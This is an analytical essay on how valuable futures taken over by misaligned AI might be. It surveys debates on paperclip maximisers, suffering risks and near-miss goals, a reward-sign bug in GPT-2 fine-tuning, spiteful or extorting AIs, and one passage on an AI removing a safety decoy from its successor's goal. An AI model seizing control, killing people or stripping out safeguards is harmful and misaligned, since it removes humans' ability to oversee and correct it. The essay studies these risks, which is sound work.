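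The scheme is an attempt to show that good successors are possible. Christiano thinks that if there are any, there are probably many. He has a weak intuition that small differences in how a civilisation arose, such as planets 10% smaller than real ones, would not change its moral value much. But a system trained by gradient descent differs from an evolved species far more than two such civilisations differ from each other. The argument therefore gives some reason for hope about minds with a history like humanity's, but much less about the minds that AI companies are building.

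A commenter also objected that people would trust the simulated civilisation only because they expected its values to resemble theirs, in which case it would be aligned. This is partly a dispute about the word "aligned", because the simulated beings would pursue their own aims and so would not be aligned in Christiano's sense. But the commenter is right that nobody can judge a future good without some values. A good successor must share enough of those values, even if nobody deliberately gave them to it.

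Christiano guessed that misaligned AIs might recover about a quarter of the expected value that humanity would lose by building them. He still strongly prefers an aligned AI, even to a misaligned one that would probably be a good successor. With an aligned AI, people can take as long as they like to work out what the universe should contain, and if the answer is strange new minds, they can create them later. Handing control to a misaligned AI is irreversible, so he treats it as a backup in case alignment proves too difficult.

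An essay from Forethought considers handing control to AIs that aim at whatever is actually good. One worry is that the result would be alien to human values. The essay replies that the handover only has to be better than the alternative, and that human values will change enormously over long periods anyway. It also suggests a compromise in which present human values govern the region of space around Earth, while AIs use distant regions to create as much value as possible.

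### Could satisfied paperclip makers be worth as much as people?

In 2024 the researcher Matthew Barnett went further, arguing that for a total utilitarian, a civilisation of misaligned AIs might be about as valuable as a human one. Total utilitarians care about the total amount of welfare, regardless of whose it is, so to prefer human control they need a reason to think it would create more welfare. Barnett considered two possible reasons and found both weak.

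One argument is that aligned AIs might be more likely to be conscious than misaligned ones. Barnett replies that we cannot tell whether an agent has experiences from how arbitrary its goal seems. People get conscious satisfaction from owning a luxury watch, and he sees no contradiction in a civilisation that gets it from paperclips. He also doubts that consciousness is rare. Many people think octopuses are conscious, though their last common ancestor with humans was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness arose separately in such different animals, it might also arise in sophisticated AIs, whether or not they share human goals.

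The octopus example only partly supports this. Octopuses and humans both evolved as animals with bodies to protect, and an AI may not need whatever made them conscious. One commenter explained that many people who worry about AI are unmoved by the example because they think of intelligence as a process for finding ways to reach goals, and of consciousness, joy and friendship as separate features that a powerful AI could lack. Barnett's argument shows that the paperclip maker might be conscious, but gives no good way to estimate how likely that is.

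Barnett also doubts the other reason, that humans might be more likely to create happy beings on purpose. He points out that few people are total utilitarians, and that people in much of the world are having fewer children. When humans create large numbers of conscious beings, it is mostly for some other purpose, such as food. People also want to preserve wild places that a utilitarian might rather use for computers running happy minds. Barnett expects that if humans keep control, they will mainly spend their resources on their own consumption. Whether the AIs that serve them are conscious will then depend on whether conscious or unconscious AIs are cheaper to use, as it would in a civilisation of misaligned AIs.

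He adds that misaligned AIs could be more utilitarian than humans, partly because he expects them to learn many human moral concepts from human data. A small, very rich human population might also contain less total welfare than a huge population of poorer AIs. He concludes that the value of alignment is unclear for a total utilitarian and may be close to zero, though he thinks it is clearly valuable for people alive now.

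If Barnett is right, the indifference claim is wrong about how much value a misaligned AI would leave. Like that claim, though, his argument suggests that what the AI is trying to make may not matter much. Satisfied staple makers would be as good as satisfied paperclip makers. The important differences would be how many minds each civilisation contained and how they felt, including whether they suffered.

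### Value by accident and value on purpose

In 2018, Christiano did not expect much value from happy paperclip makers. Even if an AI wanted some object to exist, and that object turned out to be conscious and have good experiences, he would not expect significant value from it, because nobody would be trying to make those experiences good.

Greenblatt made a similar reply to Barnett. He expects almost all value, on a broadly utilitarian view, to come from people who set out to create it. A computer designed to run the best possible experiences could contain far more value than one designed to manage a factory, even if the factory's software were conscious. The total is then easy to write down. Let *a* be the share of resources that a civilisation spends on creating value deliberately, and count each unit spent this way as 1. Let *b* be the value that each other unit produces by accident.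 The civilisation achieves

*a* + (1 − *a*)*b*.

The table uses invented numbers to compare an AI civilisation that never aims at value with a human one that spends 10% of its resources on it.

| Accidental value per unit (*b*) | AI civilisation (*a* = 0) | Human civilisation (*a* = 0.1) | Human advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 1.1 times |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.109 | 11 times |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.1001 | 1,000 times |

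Barnett's conclusion is roughly right in the first row but badly wrong in the last. Nobody knows the value of *b*, but software designed for another purpose is unlikely to have experiences close to the best possible ones.

Greenblatt also gives reasons to expect *a* to be significant for humans. Very rich people already devote large fractions of their wealth to what they describe as altruism, and he expects this to increase as people live longer, think more and get advice from smarter minds. Even a minority of altruists could make *a* significant. For example, 10% of resources might belong to people who want to create as much good as possible, while the owners of the rest compete for status. The status seekers might want land on Earth or the prettiest stars, and might sell most of their computing power cheaply to the altruists.

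Barnett answered that happiness is just as valuable when someone creates it for selfish reasons, so an AI giving itself an intensely pleasant experience counts for as much as giving the same experience to another AI. He saw no reason to treat consumption as a mere side effect, since people consume things to satisfy their preferences. Greenblatt replied that selfish beings have little reason to create many others like themselves, and that ten billion people enjoying themselves would use only a tiny part of what the universe could support. He also thought current training methods were more likely to give AIs preferences about outcomes in the world than about their own experiences.

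The alignment researcher Rohin Shah used a toy model to explain why someone should expect their own values to do better under human control. Suppose that human moral concepts could be combined into a million different sets of values. Humans hold 1,000 of these, including Shah's, and give them equal weight, so his values get a weight of 1/1,000. A misaligned AI holds *S* of the million, which the model picks at random. The chance that Shah's are among them is *S*/1,000,000, and if they are, they get a weight of 1/*S*. Their expected weight is

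(*S* / 1,000,000) × (1 / *S*) = 1/1,000,000.

Shah's values therefore do a thousand times better if humans keep control, and a utilitarian can make the same argument about utilitarianism. Barnett objected that children also replace their parents and may not share their values. Utilitarianism hardly existed 500 years ago, so it might not last among humans either. Shah agreed that this kind of change could be bad, but expected future humans to be more like him than a misaligned AI would be, because they would share more of his background. The model cannot settle this, because it assumes that the AI's values are drawn at random. If training makes an AI's values resemble those of the people who wrote its data, human control has less of an advantage.

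Greenblatt and Christiano give a good reason not to expect much accidental value, but their reply also counts against the indifference claim. If an AI in the last row of the table devoted 1% of its resources to creating value deliberately, it would achieve about 0.0101, roughly a hundred times as much as an AI that devoted none. Both numbers are small compared with 1, but the difference would matter a great deal to someone who could influence only which AI took over.

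That 1% would also have to go to the right things. Greenblatt suspects that two agents trying to create good experiences could disagree so much about which are best that one would get a hundredth as much value, or less, from the same computer. An AI that sincerely cared about happiness could therefore create much less value than its intentions suggest. Greenblatt also told Barnett that if he shared Barnett's expectations, he would campaign for humanity to give most of its resources to a carefully designed AI with moral views that people could agree were reasonable. If humans and misaligned AIs would both spend nearly everything on consumption, both would forgo almost all the value such an AI could create.

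### Caring about strange minds does not make them appear

Critics sometimes accuse people who worry about misaligned AI of prejudice against nonhuman minds. Soares rejected this in a 2023 post, writing that he would count it as a win if the future were full of weird minds having fun in ways he could hardly understand. He does not mind if AIs lack specific human preferences, such as some people's preference for vanilla ice cream over chocolate. But he thinks it is essential that they share broader ones, for example that everyone should have ice cream they enjoy, and that alien minds should get the alien things they want.

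His main point is that such preferences belong to the people who have them, even though they are about everyone else. A person might think fondly of an ant-like alien queen and hope that she gets what she wants, but this does not make the queen wish the same for humans. Similarly, an AI will not become generous towards other minds, or create any, just because generosity looks like a more universal value than a taste for vanilla.

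Several other writings turn this into a prediction. Arbital's *Cosmopolitan value*, an entry on a reference site to which Yudkowsky contributed, imagines a critic who wants to extend moral concern to AIs. The reply is that both sides would welcome a civilisation of strange beings who appreciated their own lives, but a paperclip maximiser would not produce one. On this account, the critic would also be horrified to see what the AI had built, so the disagreement is about facts. *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, adds that a superintelligence may not be conscious and that even a conscious one is unlikely to want a universe of flourishing minds. *Losing the Future*, also from the supplement, describes a region of space ten thousand light years in radius where machines harvest the energy of every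 star and nobody is happy about it.

These authors do not think a future must be human, or even designed by humans, to be good. *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient* predicts that humanity's current approach to AI will probably have drastically worse results than a random alien species would produce. Anyone who accepts this prediction distinguishes between kinds of non-human mind, like the commenter who rated evolved aliens above paperclip maximisers.

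Christiano thought the claim that broad values do not come free was trivially true, taken literally, but that Soares had misunderstood opponents such as Robin Hanson and the computer scientist Rich Sutton. As Christiano describes their view, people should not make enormous sacrifices, or keep AIs as slaves for ever, just to make sure that human values win. The present generation was shaped by, and has benefited from, some changes that earlier generations would have disliked. Examples such as paperclips make this attitude look foolish only because they rest on the assumption that whatever replaces humanity will be sterile.

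Other readers suggested that broad values might take little effort to produce, even if they would not arise automatically. Developers could train AIs together in conditions where cooperation helps them succeed, as it helped early humans. One reader imagined an AI that was made of many competing and cooperating parts and came to value its own diversity. These are only possibilities, but Soares offered little argument against them and said he was stating his position rather than defending it. Like the orthogonality thesis, his point shows that intelligence does not automatically bring concern for others, but not that AIs with such concern will be rare.

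### Respecting agents with different values

In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith (2024) focuses less on what an AI wants than on how it treats others who want something else. He points out that a total utilitarian with enough power would, at least in theory, kill everyone, just as a paperclip maximiser ("Clippy") would. Human bodies are an inefficient way to produce pleasure, and the same atoms could produce more of it in another form. So an agent with a better goal than paperclips is not necessarily safe to live with. That depends on what Carlsmith calls niceness, which includes giving some weight to what other agents want because they want it.

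He does not think people should give every preference full weight, because some agents are sadists. He has in mind something closer to liberal tolerance, in which people can do what they like with their own property as long as they do not harm others. He imagines kind, law-abiding humans who love paperclips and fill their garages with them, the way other people collect stamps. A liberal society would have no reason to interfere with them.

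Now suppose the group prospers by honest means until it owns most of the world's wealth, and everyone knows it will keep respecting other people's rights. Nobody dies, and people with other interests have plenty of room to pursue them, but most of the reachable universe becomes paperclips. Carlsmith would still consider this a catastrophic waste, but he thinks it is wrong in a very different way from murder and theft. Distant galaxies do not belong to humanity, so the dispute is like two countries racing to settle empty land, and it would not justify the violence that people may use in self-defence.

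The same reasoning limits what humans may do to others. Carlsmith thinks that someone who woke up in a peaceful civilisation that cared only about paperclips should probably leave it mostly alone, even if they could replace its factories with something more fun. It would be different if its members were torturing anyone. He also applies this reasoning to plans for sharing power. Yudkowsky once proposed that an advanced AI should carry out what all of humanity would want on reflection, including people whose values differ from its programmers'. Carlsmith argues that if humans by then share the world with AIs that are moral patients, those AIs should plausibly have a say too. If they were excluded because their values would make the future worse, many humans could be excluded for the same reason.

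He is unusually open to giving some of this respect to AIs that are not conscious. He doubts that our current concept of consciousness is clear enough to decide who counts. Aliens with different brains might have their own word for whatever they consider special about themselves, and conclude that humans lack it.

Carlsmith's example challenges the indifference claim even if the claim is right about how the galaxies are used. Two AIs could fill almost the same amount of space with paperclips, one by killing everyone and the other by competing fairly. Anyone who thinks rights matter in themselves will see a large moral difference between these futures. But the example stipulates that the fair competitors will always respect people's rights, which nobody could assume about a misaligned AI.

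### Three AIs and four moral views

Imagine three possible futures in which all humans have died and AI controls the reachable universe. In the first, the AI is an unconscious machine that makes paperclips. In the second, it is a population of conscious minds that make paperclips and enjoy it. In the third, it is an alien civilisation of curious, sociable artificial minds, with friendships and interests that humans would find hard to understand. None of these futures contains much suffering. How good each one is depends on which moral view is right.

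| Moral view | Unconscious paperclip maker | Conscious, satisfied paperclip makers | Curious, sociable alien civilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism: only pleasure and pain matter | Worthless | Good, to the extent that they feel pleasure | Good, to the extent that they feel pleasure |
| Preference satisfaction: it is good for agents to get what they want | Worthless, unless unconscious agents count | Good | Good, if they get what they want |
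| Objective list: things like knowledge and friendship are good in themselves | Worthless or nearly so | Some value from pleasure and perhaps achievement | Potentially very good |
| Human-centred: only human lives matter | Worthless | Worthless | Worthless |

A hedonist need not prefer the alien civilisation to the satisfied paperclip makers. Hedonists value curiosity and friendship only if they make minds happier, and contented paperclip makers might feel more pleasure than restless alien explorers. Neither civilisation would contain nearly as much pleasure as a universe designed to produce it, so a hedonist might score both near 0 and still much prefer either to the unconscious machine.

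The preference view is harder to apply. In *Carl Shulman on the moral status of current and future AI*, Shulman says he cares about people's experiences but also about their other concerns, such as how their children fare and whether anyone remembers them after they die. He thinks counting only preferences about one's own experiences looks arbitrary. If preferences can matter when they are not about experience, an unconscious AI's preferences might matter too. But it is unclear how much one machine's desire for paperclips should count against the desires of a trillion separate minds, or how satisfied a paperclip maximiser could ever be, since it always wants more.

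Like Barnett's argument, this view can make the content of a goal almost irrelevant to the value of the outcome. That supports the claim that arbitrary goals lead to outcomes of similar value, but not the claim that those outcomes have no value.

Objective-list theorists will usually see the biggest difference between the alien civilisation and the other two futures. The satisfied paperclip makers have pleasure but perhaps no friendship or interest in knowledge for its own sake. Objective-list theorists may disagree about how much this future is worth, depending on whether they think one good can make up for the lack of another.

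Only the human-centred view treats all three AIs alike. Barnett distinguishes two versions of it, one held by people who want the human species to continue and the other by people who care mainly about those alive now. He rejects the first because it assumes that an AI civilisation could not be equally valuable. He finds the second more persuasive, and thinks extinction would be bad mainly because everyone alive would die. On either version, an AI's projects in distant galaxies have no value, but its goal still matters if it affects whether humans survive.

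A few people also reject the usual view that an unconscious machine's projects would be worthless. One reader of Christiano's essay thought a universe of paperclips would not be so bad, since human civilisation would at least have left a permanent mark. Christiano replied that the importance of avoiding this outcome depends on how good it would be. He argued that if its value were halfway between that of extinction and that of a flourishing future, avoiding it would still be nearly as important as avoiding extinction.

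Yudkowsky and Soares do not hold the human-centred view, and they would welcome the alien civilisation, so moral theory alone cannot support their indifference claim. The claim also depends on two predictions: that AI training will almost never produce minds like the aliens', and that if it produces conscious paperclip makers instead, these will have very little happiness in total.

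## Goals that could produce something worse than paperclips

A universe of paperclips scores about 0 because it contains nothing good and nothing bad. The indifference claim holds only if other arbitrary goals also produce little that is good and little that is bad. Value fragility supports only the first part. It gives a reason to expect a future without joy, but that future may contain no pain or a great deal of it.

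Many people think some conditions are worse than death. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) cites a survey of seriously ill hospital patients in which most respondents rated relying on a feeding tube or being unable to get out of bed as worse than death. The paper defines a suffering risk as the risk of an outcome with far more severe suffering than has ever occurred on Earth. It also cites an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. If one in a billion of them suffered, 10¹⁶ minds would be suffering, over a million times the present human population.

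Suffering on this scale would not always make a future worse than paperclips. If all the other minds flourished, a classical utilitarian would still rate the future highly, but someone who thinks that no amount of happiness can make up for torture would prefer the paperclips.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) argues that futures in which humans die out "could differ tremendously in how much suffering they contain". The centre's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* distinguishes incidental suffering, an unintended result of pursuing some large goal, from suffering that an agent causes on purpose.

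### Suffering as a by-product

An AI that spreads across galaxies will probably need a vast workforce of robots and software agents. Sotala and Gloor argue that some of these workers might suffer. Pain seems to have evolved because it guides behaviour, which suggests it may be the simplest way to do so, and an AI might use it for the same reason. Humans also evolved empathy, which gives them some reason to spare others pain, but an AI with no equals may have no use for empathy.

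The workers might not even have pleasures to offset their suffering. According to one psychological theory, negative emotions prompt specific responses, as fear prompts escape, while positive ones encourage play and exploration, which build skills and friendships. An AI that wanted obedient workers might have a use for their fear but not their joy.

Simulations are another possible source of suffering. An AI might simulate people in enough detail to make them conscious, study how they react to various situations, and then delete them. It might also rerun the evolution of life on Earth to estimate how common aliens are, and so repeat the suffering of wild animals many times. Bostrom calls the mistreatment of simulated minds "mind crime".

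Nobody knows whether such workers would feel anything. If very simple algorithms can suffer, an indifferent AI would probably create huge numbers of suffering algorithms by accident, but if suffering requires a particular kind of self-model, it might create few or none. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety report that language models have a measurable internal distinction between experiences that are "good" and "bad" for them, and that this distinction becomes more coherent as models get larger. This makes it more plausible that artificial workers would have states that function like pain, but a state can influence behaviour without being felt. An AI might also be able to motivate workers entirely by different degrees of pleasure, in which case the by-product would be happiness.

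Very little of this depends on what the AI wants to make. Paperclips and staples require the same mines, probes and guards, and an AI with either goal has the same reason to study aliens. If the workers suffer, the two futures would still be about equally bad, as the indifference claim implies, but both would be worse than an empty universe. An AI that killed everyone and then broke down would be better than either.

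Some features of a goal could still affect how much suffering it causes. An AI whose goal is to make objects needs most of its workers only until it runs out of matter, whereas one whose goal is to calculate forever may always need them. If painless workers were almost as efficient, even a slight dislike of suffering might lead an AI to prevent most of it, just as slight kindness might lead it to save the people on Earth.

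Even a benevolent goal could lead an AI to cause suffering. Sotala and Gloor imagine a classical utilitarian AI that accepts Bostrom's estimate that 10¹⁴ potential lives are lost for every second of delay in settling space. Spending a day designing robots that feel no pain would lose nearly 10¹⁹ potential lives, so the AI might send robots that suffer.

### Near misses

A near miss is an AI whose goals are close to human values but wrong in a way that could cause great harm. Brian Tomasik describes two imaginary cases in *Astronomical suffering from slightly misaligned AI*, an essay on his website Reducing Suffering. In one, people ask an AI to fill the galaxies with happy creatures, but it slightly misunderstands happiness and creates minds with severe depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. It creates as many of these minds as it can, whereas a paperclip maximiser would create minds only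 where they were useful. They are also the kind of minds whose suffering humans care about most.

In the other case, the AI has a function *V* that perfectly represents human values and scores every possible future, but a sign error makes it maximise −*V*. It then seeks the future that humans would consider worst. This would be far worse than the botched attempt at happiness, because the AI would be trying to make things bad. A more accurate description of its makers' values would make the result even worse.

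Tomasik gives an everyday example of a small error that reverses a message. In 2016, an aide to John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, asked its IT staff about a suspicious email. A staff member meant to call it "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", and hackers got into Podesta's account, whereas a reply of gibberish would have done no harm.

Yudkowsky takes this danger seriously, even though he is the best-known source of the indifference claim. In *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (2017), he uses "hyperexistential" for any outcome worse than an AI that quickly kills everyone and makes paperclips. He argues that engineers should keep an AI's design far from any design that would produce such an outcome. An AI that maximises *V* breaks this rule, because it differs from one that maximises −*V* by a single sign.

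He considers adding a decoy, *W*, to the goal. Under *V* + *W*, the worst possible outcome is someone writing a certain meaningless string on a piece of paper. If the sign flips, the AI fills the universe with pieces of paper with that string on them, which is no worse than paperclips. But the decoy would not last, because the AI would realise that nobody would ever write the string if its own goal did not mention it. The easiest way to prevent the disaster would then be to leave *W* out of its successor's goal.

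Yudkowsky prefers that an early AI not represent complete human values. It would do limited tasks and avoid side effects that its operators had not approved. If people helped train it by labelling bad outcomes, they could give death and fates worse than death the same label. If its goal were then reversed, it would not aim for anything worse than death. This is harder to do with a language model that has learned from human writing what people dread most, though its makers could still try to keep that knowledge out of its goals.

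He reconciles this concern with the indifference claim by treating fates worse than death as rare. Most simple goals, he writes, lead an AI to rearrange the universe in a way that merely kills people, and only an AI that picks out particular, very bad outcomes would do worse. That may be true of all possible goals, but engineers aim for human values, and goals that narrowly miss those values can be among the worst.

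Tomasik is not sure that near misses would cause more suffering overall than paperclip maximisers. The AI that got happiness wrong might have learned enough from people to avoid causing the worst suffering, while a paperclip maximiser would run a simulation full of torture if that were useful. An AI with a distorted idea of sentience might also create far fewer minds that can suffer than humans would. He thinks the strongest reason for concern is that errors like the flipped sign could be so devastating that they matter even if they are very unlikely.

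### A flipped sign in a real system

Something like this has happened on a small scale. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes training the language model GPT-2 to continue passages from books cheerfully. People read four possible continuations of each passage and picked the most positive and happy one. The researchers told them to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, whatever its mood. The researchers then used these choices for reinforcement learning from human feedback, with the usual penalty for departing too far from the original model.

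While reorganising the code, the researchers introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. That reversal alone would usually have produced nonsense, but the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so training pushed the model toward low scores while keeping its language natural. The model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the starting passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. They later suggested giving every labeller a way to stop the process, like the cord that lets workers halt a Toyota production line.

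Ziegler and colleagues called the result "maximally bad output", but it was maximally bad only by the standard in their instructions, and it did little harm. Still, the incident shows why a near miss can differ from a random failure. The model could find the text people rated worst because it had learned how they ranked text, and the same ranking identifies both the best and the worst. A model with no information about people's preferences would have had no way to find that text.

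In a 2020 online discussion, *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, people argued about whether a similar bug could cause a disaster in a much more powerful system. One participant, who had made this kind of mistake many times, said that the system usually just fails to learn anything. If a system started with no knowledge and trained on the reverse of the intended goal, this person put the chance of it killing everyone before anyone noticed at under one in a million. Another participant's estimate fell from about 1 in 3,000 to about 1 in 30,000 during the discussion. This participant noted that the error had already occurred at a major AI company, and worried that the people in charge of a later system might be negligent or that the system might learn too quickly for them to react.

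The lower estimate depends on the order of training. Its defender accepted that such a bug seemed possible if engineers inserted a goal into a system that already knew a great deal, but doubted that anyone would build AI that way. Developers now do something partly similar, as they did with GPT-2. They train a model on an enormous amount of text and then shape its behaviour. However, they do not insert a finished goal, and they can watch the behaviour change during training. Anyone monitoring the training would probably notice a reversed reward within hours.

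### Spite, sadism and threats

An AI could also cause suffering on purpose without any bug. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023) defines spite as a preference, at least in some conditions, for frustrating what others want for its own sake. Spite can make conflict more likely because a spiteful agent minds destruction less if its opponent also loses, and values victory more because its opponent ends up with less.

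Suppose two AIs must divide 100 galaxies. If they fight, they destroy 20, and each has an even chance of winning the remaining 80. An AI that cares only about its own share expects 40 from war, so it will accept any deal that gives it at least 40. Now suppose that each AI also counts every galaxy the other holds as a loss of half a galaxy to itself. If a deal gives it *x* galaxies, it will accept when

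*x* − ½(100 − *x*) ≥ 40 − ½ × 40,

which means that *x* must be at least 46.7. Without spite, any division between 40–60 and 60–40 would prevent a war. With spite, the division must lie between about 47–53 and 53–47. Since neither AI knows exactly what the other will accept, a narrower range makes it more likely that one of them demands too much and they fight.

Removing spite also has a drawback, because rivals may make worse offers to an AI known to be less spiteful. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* therefore judges an attempt to reduce spite only "moderately more likely to be net-positive than net-negative". It also leaves open how to train an AI that can deter attacks without becoming vengeful.

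The centre's more recent *Model Persona Research Agenda* also covers AIs that might want to create suffering when they are not fighting anyone, because they are spiteful, sadistic or eager to punish. A persona here is a bundle of traits that tend to occur together, so training that encourages one bad trait might also encourage others. *A Case for Model Persona Research* (Warncke, Riché and Tan, 2025) argues that preventing malicious personas would probably reduce the risks of both extinction and vast suffering.

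How likely an AI is to have such motives depends partly on how human it is. A paperclip maximiser, for example, doesn't hate anyone. The researcher Tom Davidson has said that revenge and sadism are more likely in humans than in AIs with alien minds. A participant in the 2020 discussion similarly said that no other kind of mind is closer than a human mind to one that would torture people.

But language models learn from human writing, which includes many cruel and vengeful characters. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the idea that a language model first learns to simulate many characters, and further training then brings out one of them, the assistant. If this is right, future AIs may be less alien than Davidson assumes. They could inherit human kindness, which would improve the prospects of people alive today, or human cruelty, which could make the future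 worse than one controlled by a paperclip maximiser.

People who control a superintelligence could also do terrible things with it. *David Althaus's Shortform* is less concerned with lone sadists than with fanatics who think it is morally right to inflict extreme suffering on wrongdoers, and who may count everyone outside their ideology as a wrongdoer. Sotala and Gloor consider an AI that obeys its makers and gives every living person a galaxy to rule without restrictions. They think some of these people would almost certainly use their galaxies for cruelty. Someone who cares mainly about avoiding the worst outcomes may therefore prefer an indifferent AI to human control.

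Even an AI with no spite might create minds in pain because another agent would make concessions to get it to stop. This kind of extortion works only on an agent that cares about suffering. A rival could threaten a paperclip maximiser by melting paperclips, which would hurt nobody. As Yudkowsky points out, an AI that holds human values but cannot resist extortion gives its enemies a reason to bring about whatever humans most want to avoid.

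The Center on Long-Term Risk is studying one remedy, called safe Pareto improvements. These are changes to how agents bargain that leave every party better off, whatever strategies they started with. For example, two AIs on the verge of war might agree to calculate who would win and divide the galaxies accordingly, without destroying any. One worry is that early decisions in AI development could rule out such agreements later.

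### Trade and threats between distant civilisations

Civilisations that never meet could still influence each other through threats or through acausal trade, which relies on prediction alone. Suppose a distant civilisation wants happy minds to exist everywhere, including in places it can't reach, and an AI here wants paperclips everywhere. Each works out that the other probably exists and is reasoning in the same way. The AI then sets aside some galaxies for happy minds, because it predicts that the civilisation will make paperclips only if AIs like it make room for happy minds.

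The same reasoning allows for extortion. An AI might decide to create suffering unless it predicts that the distant civilisation is making paperclips to prevent that suffering. The civilisation's best defence is to be an agent that never gives in, since nobody gains by threatening it. But each side may try to settle its policy before considering the other's, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws away the steering wheel. This is called a commitment race. If the AI commits to its threat and the civilisation commits to refusing, the AI creates the suffering.

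Greenblatt and Wei Dai, who has long written about decision theory and AI, disagreed in a 2024 online exchange about whether a universe under misaligned AI would be better or worse than an empty one. Greenblatt thought it would have some positive value, perhaps half from acausal trade and half from what the AI itself wanted. Wei Dai was very uncertain but guessed that its value would be negative on average, partly because he gives some weight to moral views that focus on suffering.

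Greenblatt saw no strong reason to expect extreme harm from the AI's own projects. He expected them to have roughly no value, good or bad, with some chance of being good. He accepted that an AI might cause suffering by accident, but thought this suffering would be much less bad, for the same amount of computing, than the best experiences are good. He guessed that the worst possible use of a computer might be about five times as bad as the best use is good. Wei Dai thought the imbalance could be larger.

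These views can be combined with the earlier formula for accidental and deliberate value. Let *a* be the share of resources that the AI spends on creating the best experiences, *c* the share it spends on creating the worst, and *b* the accidental value of each remaining unit, which may now be negative. If the worst is five times as bad as the best is good, the total is

*a* + (1 − *a* − *c*)*b* − 5*c*.

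The three AIs in the table, whose numbers are invented, all spend more than 98% of their resources on paperclips.

| Best experiences (*a*) | Worst experiences (*c*) | Accidental value per unit (*b*) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 0 | 0.01 |
| 1% | None | −0.02 | About −0.01 |
| 1% | 0.3% | 0 | −0.005 |

All the totals are close to 0 compared with the best achievable future, but only the first AI's is above 0. Nobody can estimate *b* or *c* accurately enough to know the sign. Sotala and Gloor report an argument for optimism by Shulman, that if civilisations devote even a little of their resources to experiences designed to be as good or as bad as possible, a weak preference for good ones could outweigh everything else. The argument applies only if the AI, or someone it trades with, has such a preference.

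Greenblatt was also fairly optimistic about trade. Carrying out a threat wastes resources, so he expected threats to destroy less value than trade creates. He thought agents could avoid commitment races with a simple policy: once they understand what it would have been reasonable to commit to, they act as if they had committed to it all along. He thought this would probably work, but not that it was obvious. Wei Dai was less confident, and also worried that a misaligned AI would compete with better civilisations for influence over vulnerable AIs elsewhere. In reply, Greenblatt doubted that extortion would affect more than 5% of usable resources and guessed that the gains from trade might be worth 10% of the value of our universe, though he called himself wildly uncertain about both.

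Wei Dai then argued that our universe may be such a small part of reality that a civilisation's main effect is on what happens elsewhere. If an aligned AI influences the rest of reality for the better and a misaligned one for the worse, this could outweigh anything either does here. Greenblatt answered that a small universe also has little to offer anyone else, so its influence should shrink in proportion. Trading favours with distant civilisations could still matter more than local events if they cared more about what happens here than the AI in charge did, because both sides would then gain a lot.

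This part of the dispute is hard to settle because it depends on what kinds of civilisations exist and how well they can predict each other, and nobody has observed any of them.

### When getting closer makes things worse

An AI whose goals nearly match human ones could produce a worse outcome than an AI whose goals are less similar. For example, suppose humans want an AI to create many minds and to care how those minds feel. An AI that acquired only the first goal could create many minds that suffer, which could be worse than if it had acquired neither.

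| | Does not care how minds feel | Cares how minds feel |
|---|---|---|
| Has no wish to create minds | Near 0, or lower if its workers suffer | Near 0, with little suffering |
| Wants to create many minds | Possibly far below 0 | Possibly very good |

An AI that wants to create minds and cares how minds feel might create a wonderful future, and an AI with neither value would make something like paperclips. If training instils only the wish to create minds, the result could be worse than paperclips. Instilling only the concern for how minds feel would be much safer. The order in which an AI acquires human values can therefore matter as much as how many it acquires.

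Tomasik plots near-miss risk against the amount of alignment research humanity does. The risk is close to zero with no research, because the AI's goals would have nothing to do with human values, and it is zero with perfect research. It peaks somewhere in between, and nobody knows which side of the peak humanity is on now. The curve leaves out both the good that alignment could do and suffering from other causes, so it is not an argument for abandoning alignment research. Tomasik thinks people worried about near misses could achieve more by studying how to avoid them than by trying to change the total amount of research.

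Tomasik's most uncomfortable example is an AI taught to oppose suffering. Suppose the future would normally contain a millionth of the maximum possible suffering. The AI could prevent at most that millionth, but if the sign of its goal flipped, it would create as much suffering as possible. Teaching it to oppose suffering would therefore do harm on average if the chance of a flip was greater than about one in a million. The estimates from the 2020 discussion fall on both sides of that figure. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and has no settled view on its conclusion. The calculation also does not apply to someone who mainly wants to create happiness, since most futures contain little of the possible happiness and a reversed goal could not remove much.

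Sotala and Gloor expect ordinary alignment work to reduce the risk of suffering, because most people's values oppose it. They also suggest preparing for failure, since it should be much easier to build an AI that avoids creating terrible futures than one that creates an ideal future. Engineers could give an AI a simple fallback goal that takes over if its main goal fails certain safety checks. The fallback would need to be chosen carefully, because if it were to reduce suffering, any other superintelligences could control the AI by threatening to create more suffering.

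## Evidence from trained models about which goals to expect

A paperclip maximiser, a near miss and a sadist would leave very different universes, so it matters which is most likely to be built by accident. Bostrom and Yudkowsky first made their predictions before today's language models existed. Researchers can now ask these models what they prefer and watch how they misbehave, which gives some evidence about whether a misaligned AI's goals would be as arbitrary as making paperclips.

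### Human text or reinforcement learning

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous amount of human writing, a stage called pretraining. They then use reinforcement learning, based on human feedback and, increasingly, on automatic checks such as whether code passes its tests. Much of the disagreement about AI goals is over which stage will shape those goals more.

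Barnett expects pretraining to influence unaligned AIs' preferences the most. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he predicts that these preferences will be similar, but not identical, to those implicit in human text. He thinks a model that has absorbed so many human ideas about what is valuable will probably form its preferences from them, so he sees little reason to expect anything as "random" as a desire for paperclips.

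Davidson similarly argues in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025) that the world divides naturally into high-level concepts that humans and AIs both learn. He expects even an AI that seized power to have goals that people would recognise and broadly approve of.

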